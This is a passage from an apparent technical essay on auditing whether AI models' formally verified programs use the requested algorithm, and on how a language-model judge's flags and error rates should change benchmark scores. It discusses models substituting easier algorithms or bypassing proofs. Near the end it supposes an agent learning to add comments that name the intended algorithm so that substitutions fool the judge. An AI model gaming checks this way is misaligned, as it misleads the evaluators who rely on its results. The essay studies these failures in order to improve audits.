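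Stanford's MOSS home page, *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, calls it a misuse to rely only on the tool's similarity scores, which are "certainly not a proof of plagiarism". Someone has to read the matching code, and the case for plagiarism has to stand without the tool. Simon and colleagues give the same advice about similarity scores in general, after testing both MOSS and JPlag.

Excluding shared code removes some matches that aren't evidence of copying. Instructors can supply starter code to MOSS with the `b` option and to JPlag with `bc`. Simon and colleagues tried this with 29 common segments from four courses. Excluding a segment reduced the number of matching lines in 26 cases with JPlag but in fewer than half with MOSS, where the overall reduction wasn't statistically significant. A segment's length didn't predict its effect in MOSS well. A set of simple arithmetic methods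 accounted for about 36% of matching lines, while a segment two thirds as long accounted for less than 1%.

The researchers did not check whether JPlag removed only the code they meant it to remove, and they measured matches, not accusations. Their results therefore don't show how many innocent students these tools have implicated, or how many excluding that code would protect. The MOSS page and the UC Irvine guide don't give these numbers either.

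MOSS's `m` option ignores any passage that appears in more than a chosen number of submissions. Simon and colleagues advise against using it routinely, because the right number varies between assignments. Using it would be worse in a fidelity audit, because if most submissions use the intended algorithm, the passages they share may be the best evidence of it, and MOSS would ignore them.

### Measuring the false-flag rate

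To measure a false-flag rate, an auditor runs the audit on programs that people have confirmed as faithful, in as many forms as possible, and counts the rejections.

Suppose the audit flags none of 60 such programs. If its true false-flag rate is p and the programs are an independent random sample, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For p = 5%, the chance is about 4.6%, so a rate that high is only just implausible. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

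p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049, or about 5%.

If an audit flags none of the faithful programs it tests, dividing 3 by the number of programs gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its false-flag rate. To bring that limit below 1%, the audit would have to test 299 faithful programs without a false flag. If it flagged 3 of 60 faithful programs, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%.

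The overall figure can hide a problem with one kind of variant. If the 60 programs include 12 hybrids and the audit flags none of them, the upper limit on the false-flag rate for hybrids alone is 22%. The overall rate also depends on the mix of variants. An audit that flags 30% of recursive programs and no others has a false-flag rate of 3% on a test set that is one tenth recursive, but 24% on submissions that are four fifths recursive. An auditor should therefore report a rate for each kind of variant and weight the rates by how common each kind is among faithful submissions.

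Collections of verified variants could supply some of the programs. *64 versions of algorithm 64, verified* (Filliâtre, 2026), for example, is about Hoare's quicksort. No flags on 64 versions would give an upper limit of 4.6% on the false-flag rate if they were a random sample of faithful submissions, but a set that one expert chose is unlikely to be such a sample. The set would be more useful for finding which forms an audit can't handle. Someone would also have to check each version against the task's criterion, which could exclude some of them, for example by requiring a random pivot.

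### Reducing false flags, and the cost

The easiest remedy is to list the accepted variants in the task description. A quicksort task could state that partitioning may build new lists and that the program may use insertion sort on pieces of up to 16 elements. But an expert has to think of the variants in advance, and careless wording creates loopholes. If the task allowed insertion sort on "small" pieces without defining "small", a program could set its cutoff at a million elements.

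Adding references helps most when solutions fall into a few common forms. In Luxton-Reilly and colleagues' data, using the five most common graphs instead of only the most common one would raise coverage from 77% to 99% for `reverse`, but only from 10% to 35% for `weeklyPay`. Someone also has to confirm that each new reference uses the intended algorithm, because a mislabeled one would let through every submission that resembles it.

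An auditor can also require two judges to agree before rejecting a program. Suppose each judge flags 10% of faithful programs and accepts 20% of substituted ones. If their errors are independent, the pair flags only 1% of faithful programs but accepts 36% of substituted ones, because either judge can let a program through. But two language models may well wrongly flag the same unusual hybrid, and then the second judge adds cost but little protection.

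Human review of rejections is more reliable and need not take long. In the hypothetical audit of 100 submissions near the start, a reviewer would read the 23 rejected programs and could restore all 8 faithful ones. The reviewer wouldn't see the 5 substitutions that were wrongly accepted, so someone should also read a random sample of the accepted programs.

Simon and colleagues describe a procedure for plagiarism cases in which a teacher first confirms that the flagged programs are similar and then investigates why. In a fidelity audit, a reviewer can similarly check first whether the judge described the code correctly, and then whether the criterion excludes that code. For example, a judge may correctly report that a hybrid quicksort contains an insertion sort but wrongly reject the program for that reason.

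Letting developers contest rejections would catch some of the mistakes that reviewers miss. The auditor would publish each rejected program with the reason, and the model's developer could reply by pointing to the lines that carry out the intended algorithm. The model could write the reply, but models can argue well for a wrong answer, so a reviewer should require evidence from the code or from running it. The program must also stay unchanged, because a revised program would be another attempt at the task.

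P³ has no such step, so an agent has to abandon a faithful but unusual program if the compliance check wrongly rejects it.

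## How audit results should change a score

An audit's flags don't affect a score until the people running the benchmark adopt a rule for counting flagged solutions. Gemini-3 Flash produced verified solutions to 43 of AlgoVeri's 77 Dafny tasks, and the judge accepted 31 of them. Its score could reasonably be 43, 31 or something in between, depending on what the score is for.

### Four rules for flagged solutions

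The strictest rule counts a flagged solution as a failure. Zhao and colleagues use it for their final scores, and Li and colleagues' joint criterion for P³ has the same effect. This rule suits a score that measures whether a model can implement and verify the requested algorithm, since a verified bubble sort is little evidence that the model could have verified heapsort. The rule also treats every flag as correct, so a model fails a whole task for each false flag.

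Partial credit gives a flagged solution a weight between 0 and 1. It suits someone who needs a correct program and prefers, but doesn't require, a particular algorithm. The weight should reflect how useful the substitute is. A linear scan is nearly as good as a binary search on a short list, while an exponential-time program may be useless. A program that bypasses the proof should get no credit, so partial credit needs an audit that separates bypasses from substitutions, which AlgoVeri's does not.

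Zhao and colleagues also report the verified and audited scores side by side. The verified score measures whether a model can produce a correct program with a proof, and the audited score measures whether it can do so with the requested algorithm. Readers can choose the score that fits their purpose, although many will quote only one number.

Human review of flagged programs suits decisions about individual programs, such as whether to deploy one. It would also be feasible for a benchmark the size of AlgoVeri, where the judge removed about 80 solved tasks in total across seven models and three languages.

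### How the rule affects the ranking

Six pairs of models in AlgoVeri's Dafny results change places when flagged solutions stop counting, including these three:

| Models | Tasks before the judge | Tasks after the judge | Weight that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.3 Codex | 43 and 38 | 31 and 33 | 0.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B | 34 and 27 | 22 and 26 | 0.36 |
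| Devstral 2 and Qwen3-235B | 26 and 25 | 14 and 23 | 0.90 |

The last column applies to partial credit. If a flagged solution earns a fraction w of full credit, Gemini scores 31 + 12w and Codex scores 33 + 5w. The scores are equal when w is 2/7, or about 0.29, and Gemini leads when w is higher.

Gemini had up to 15 rounds to repair each solution, while Codex had up to 8. Gemini's pass rate in Dafny nearly tripled over its rounds, so Codex might well have improved with more. Li and colleagues avoid this imbalance by giving every system the same limits of $30 and 180 minutes per task.

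Codex's two-task lead after the judge could also easily be due to chance. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the gap depends only on tasks that one solved and the other didn't. The evidence for Codex would be strongest if there were only two such tasks and it solved both, but two coin tosses match half the time. Gemini's five-task lead before the judge isn't firm evidence either. Even if the models differed on only five tasks, five coin tosses all match about 6% of the time.

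Changing the rule moved the gap between these two models by seven tasks, but the results don't establish which model is better under either rule. In the other two pairs in the table, which had equal budgets, the gap moved by 11 and 10 tasks.

### VeriBench's conjunctive score

A benchmark can also combine several checks into one number. Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, give an agent a Python program and ask for a Lean version with theorems about it and proofs of those theorems. Their Smooth Conjunctive Score for Code verification, or SCSC, is a geometric mean of five factors:

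SCSC = (IC₁ · IC₂ · TE₁ · D₁ · D₂)^(1/5)

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| IC₁ | 1 if Lean accepts the agent's file as well-typed, otherwise 0 |
| IC₂ | Share of the agent's theorems that have complete proofs |
| TE₁ | A language-model judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well the agent's theorems match the reference theorems |
| D₁ | 1 if the reference program passes its own tests, otherwise 0 |
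| D₂ | Share of the reference theorems that have complete proofs |

If any factor is zero, the whole score is zero. With an ordinary average, by contrast, a file that type-checks could get a good score even if its theorems had nothing to do with the task. D₁ and D₂ measure the quality of the benchmark's own reference files, so Miranda and colleagues rank agents by the geometric mean of the first three factors only. The last column below shows what an ordinary average of those three would give:

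| System | IC₁ | IC₂ | TE₁ | Geometric mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.289 | 0.446 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.224 | 0.404 |
| One call to Sonnet 4.6 | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 | 0.209 | 0.232 |

Claude Code has a far higher ordinary average than a single call to the same model, mostly because all of its files type-check. Their geometric means are close because Claude Code completes a smaller share of its proofs.

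These published scores are less strict than the formula suggests, because Miranda and colleagues average each factor over all tasks before combining them. Suppose an agent proves all its theorems on one task but states the wrong ones, and on another task states the right theorems but proves none. Each task scores zero, but the averaged factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which give a score of 0.63. Miranda and colleagues also release scores for each task, and an audit should start from those, because a correct algorithm on one task doesn't make up for a missing proof on another.

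None of the five factors checks which algorithm a program uses, but a benchmark could add a fidelity factor that does. If every factor is either 0 or 1, the geometric mean is too, so adding this factor is the same as counting a flagged solution as a failure. If the fidelity factor can take values in between, the partial credit depends on how many other factors there are. For example, a fidelity factor of 0.5 gives a score of 0.79 alongside two perfect factors and 0.87 alongside four. The number of other factors is a poor basis for setting a substitution penalty, so it is better to report a fidelity audit in separate columns.

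### Correcting for the audit's errors

All of these rules take the audit's verdicts as they are. If its error rates are known, a simple formula can correct the total. Let f be the share of verified solutions that are faithful, t the true-accept rate and e the false-accept rate. The audit accepts a share t of the faithful solutions and a share e of the others, so the share a that it accepts overall is

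a = t·f + e·(1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (a − e) / (t − e)

The faithful share equals (accepted share − false-accept rate) / (true-accept rate − false-accept rate). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

For Gemini, a is 31/43, or 0.72. Zhao and colleagues don't report their judge's error rates, so the rates used here are examples. If t is 0.9 and e is 0.2, f is (0.72 − 0.2)/0.7, or 0.74, which is about 32 of the 43 solutions.

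| True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Gemini-3 Flash | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No correction | 31 tasks (40%) | 33 tasks (43%) |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 32 tasks (42%) | 36 tasks (47%) |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 38 tasks (50%) | 38 tasks (49%) |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 26 tasks (34%) | 31 tasks (40%) |

The percentages are shares of all 77 tasks. In the third row, the formula gives Codex 42 faithful solutions, so the table caps the count at the 38 it had.

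The audited score is too low if the audit wrongly flags more solutions than it wrongly passes, and too high if it wrongly passes more. For example, if the audit passes 90% of faithful solutions (t = 0.9) and 20% of substituted ones (e = 0.2), the errors cancel only when two thirds of the solutions are faithful.

Having a person review only the solutions the judge flags can make a score less accurate. At those rates, about 32 of Gemini's 43 solutions would be faithful. The judge would wrongly flag about three of them and wrongly accept about two of the other 11, so its total of 31 is nearly right. If a person then reviewed only the 12 flagged solutions and restored the three faithful ones, the score would rise to 34, which is further from the true count. Reviewing some of the accepted solutions as well would avoid this.

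The correction works only if t is greater than e. If they are equal, the audit's verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, the formula greatly magnifies any error in a. The rates also have to hold for the programs being scored, which they may not, because a judge that easily catches hand-written linear scans may do much worse on the substitutions that models actually make.

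The formula can also give impossible answers. The judge accepted 19 of Gemini's 20 solutions in Verus, and with a true-accept rate of 0.9 and a false-accept rate of 0.2, the corrected share is 107%. Those rates could still be right, because if all 20 solutions were faithful, a judge with a true-accept rate of 0.9 would accept at least 19 of them 39% of the time. The sensible estimate is then 100%, with a wide interval.

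### Using a human-labeled sample

In practice, an auditor has to estimate t and e from a human-labeled validation set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the 1978 correction to language-model judges and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates. If people label m₁ faithful and m₀ substituted programs, and the judge then audits n others, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

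[ a(1 − a)/n + f²·t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − f)²·e(1 − e)/m₀ ] / (t − e)²

Suppose the judge accepted 45 of 50 faithful programs and 10 of 50 substituted ones, which gives the rates of 0.9 and 0.2. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval for Gemini runs from about 22 to 41 faithful solutions. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from the first term, because there are only 43 solutions to audit. Labeling more programs to measure the judge would therefore narrow the interval only slightly.

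Labeling the 43 solutions themselves would take less work and remove the need for a correction. A judge is more useful when there are many more programs than people can read. Even then, Lee and colleagues show that using the same number of human labels on a random sample of the programs can give a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. If the judge is equally accurate on faithful and substituted programs and can audit an unlimited number of them, it must be right at least 85% of the time to have any chance of beating human labels alone. At 90%, it does better only if the faithful share is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested was good enough on a dataset of human votes between chatbot replies, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier dataset.

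Prediction-powered inference is an alternative to the 1978 correction that doesn't need t or e. It starts with the share of programs that the judge accepts and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on a labeled sample. Suppose the judge accepts 72% of a large set of programs. In a random sample of 100 more, it accepts 70 and people find that 75 are faithful. The estimate is 72% plus 5 points, or 77%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a lower variance than the 1978 correction in large samples.

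Which method is better depends on where the labeled programs come from. Prediction-powered inference requires them to be a random sample of the submissions being scored. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the share of faithful programs differs between the labeled programs and the rest. The 1978 correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both groups, so it suits a purpose-built validation set, where half the programs may be substitutions even if only a tenth of real submissions are.

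### Comparing two models

If the judge has the same error rates for Gemini and Codex, the correction can't put Gemini ahead. Before any capping, Codex leads by (2 + 5e)/(t − e) tasks, which is positive whenever t > e. But the rates may well differ, for example because one model writes more recursive programs and the judge often flags those. If t and e were 0.8 and 0.1 for Gemini but 0.9 and 0.2 for Codex, Gemini would lead by 38 tasks to 36.

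Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly sharing the rates can go wrong. The study had language models judge answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
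|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| 1978 correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| 1978 correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the estimate much worse and produced an interval that lay entirely in the wrong direction. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers (t − e = 0.38) than Gemma's (t − e = 0.09). Prediction-powered inference, which used a separate labeled sample for each model, got the direction right, but its estimate was too high.

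Fiedler recommends measuring t − e separately for each model and making weaker claims if it is low or differs much between models. Similar values don't guarantee a safe comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the data didn't rule out equal values of t − e. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

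### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts make missed substitutions more likely. If an audit's errors are independent, it rejects all of n substituted programs with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

| False-accept rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 67% | 89% |
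| 0.30 | 30% | 83% | 97% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If all ten programs are nearly identical, the judge may treat them all the same way, and the chance stays close to e. The true chance usually lies between e and the figure that assumes independent errors.

Repeated attempts also make the correction less useful. With t at 0.9, e at 0.2 and ten independent attempts, the audit passes nearly every task with ten faithful programs and 89% of tasks with ten substituted ones. The difference between the rates shrinks from 0.7 to about 0.11, so the formula multiplies errors by about nine instead of 1.4.

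Separate attempts have this effect, but AlgoVeri's repair rounds don't, because the model never sees the judge's verdicts. Four models had ten attempts at each Dafny task. Their published single-attempt averages can be used to estimate how many verified programs they produced per solved task, assuming those averages come from the same ten attempts.

| Model | Verified programs per solved task | Share of verified programs rejected | Share of solved tasks lost |
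|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 7.8 | 28% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 6.8 | 27% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 36% | 35% |
| Devstral 2 | 2.7 | 33% | 46% |

The judge rejected about the same share of programs from each model, but the two Qwen models lost far fewer tasks. They submitted more programs per task, which made it more likely both that at least one was faithful and that the judge would wrongly accept one. The published figures can't separate these effects. The reversal between Devstral and Qwen3-235B may therefore partly reflect how many programs each model submitted.

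A simple remedy is to audit one program per task, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the judge, such as the first program the verifier accepts. If a benchmark is meant to reward finding a faithful solution within ten attempts, people should check at least a sample of the tasks that pass.

### One judge for guidance and scoring

If an agent sees a judge's verdicts and retries until it passes, a final score from that same judge no longer measures much.

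Suppose an agent writes a faithful program 70% of the time and a substituted one 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. The judge's true-accept rate is 0.9 and its false-accept rate is 0.2, so out of every 100 attempts it accepts 63 faithful programs and 6 substituted ones. If the agent keeps trying until it passes, 63 of every 69 finished programs, or 91%, are faithful, compared with 70% without the judge's guidance.

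If the same judge scores the finished programs and gives the same verdicts as before, it accepts 100% of them. The correction then gives an impossible score of (1 − 0.2)/0.7, or 114%, because the error rates no longer apply to programs that have already passed this judge. A different judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes would accept 84% of the programs, and the correction would then recover the true 91%.

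This example is optimistic because it assumes the agent learns nothing from the verdicts. An agent might discover that a comment naming the intended algorithm helps a program pass, and more of its later substitutions would then get through. Training a model on the judge's verdicts could also teach it to add such comments. P³'s scores could have a similar problem if its built-in compliance check also made the final decision.

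Two judges built on the same model may also share mistakes, even with different prompts. Similarly, a judge may favor an agent from its own model family. VeriBench uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to judge theorems and to run Claude Code, and Miranda and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect. The judge gave Codex 0.102 and Claude Code 0.098, which shows no obvious favoritism. But Claude Code's theorems might have deserved an even lower score, and only human labels could determine whether they did.

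### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for studies that use language-model judges asks researchers to state whether they corrected their results, how they obtained the labeled sample, the judge's error rates and what each interval covers. A fidelity audit also needs to report its criterion and its number of attempts. For Gemini's Dafny result, a complete entry might look like this, with invented error rates:

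| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The algorithm named in the task, written without library routines, with a published list of accepted variants |
| Judge | Exact model version, full prompt, settings and date |
| Attempts | One attempt with up to 15 repair rounds; the model never sees the judge's verdict |
| Verified score | 43 of 77 (56%) |
| Audited score | 31 of 77 (40%), with proof bypasses, library calls and other algorithms counted separately |
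| True-accept rate | 45 of 50 (90%), 95% interval 79% to 96% |
| False-accept rate | 10 of 50 (20%), 95% interval 11% to 33% |
| Corrected score | 32 of 77 (42%), 95% interval 29% to 53% |

The interval in the last row covers uncertainty about which verified solutions are faithful, but not about how many solutions Gemini would verify in another run.

The exact version of a judge matters because evidence about its accuracy may apply only to the version tested. In the conference abstract for VeriBench, Miranda and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between a judge's scores and those of five human raters. In the longer paper, they say they no longer have the files needed to reproduce a 0.70 result, and they report 0.61 for a different judge. Neither figure is for the Sonnet judge that produced the published scores.

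If nobody has measured the error rates, a report can still give both scores and a range based on stated assumptions. For Gemini, a true-accept rate of at least 0.8 and a false-accept rate of at most 0.3 would put the corrected score between 34% and 50%, before allowing for chance.
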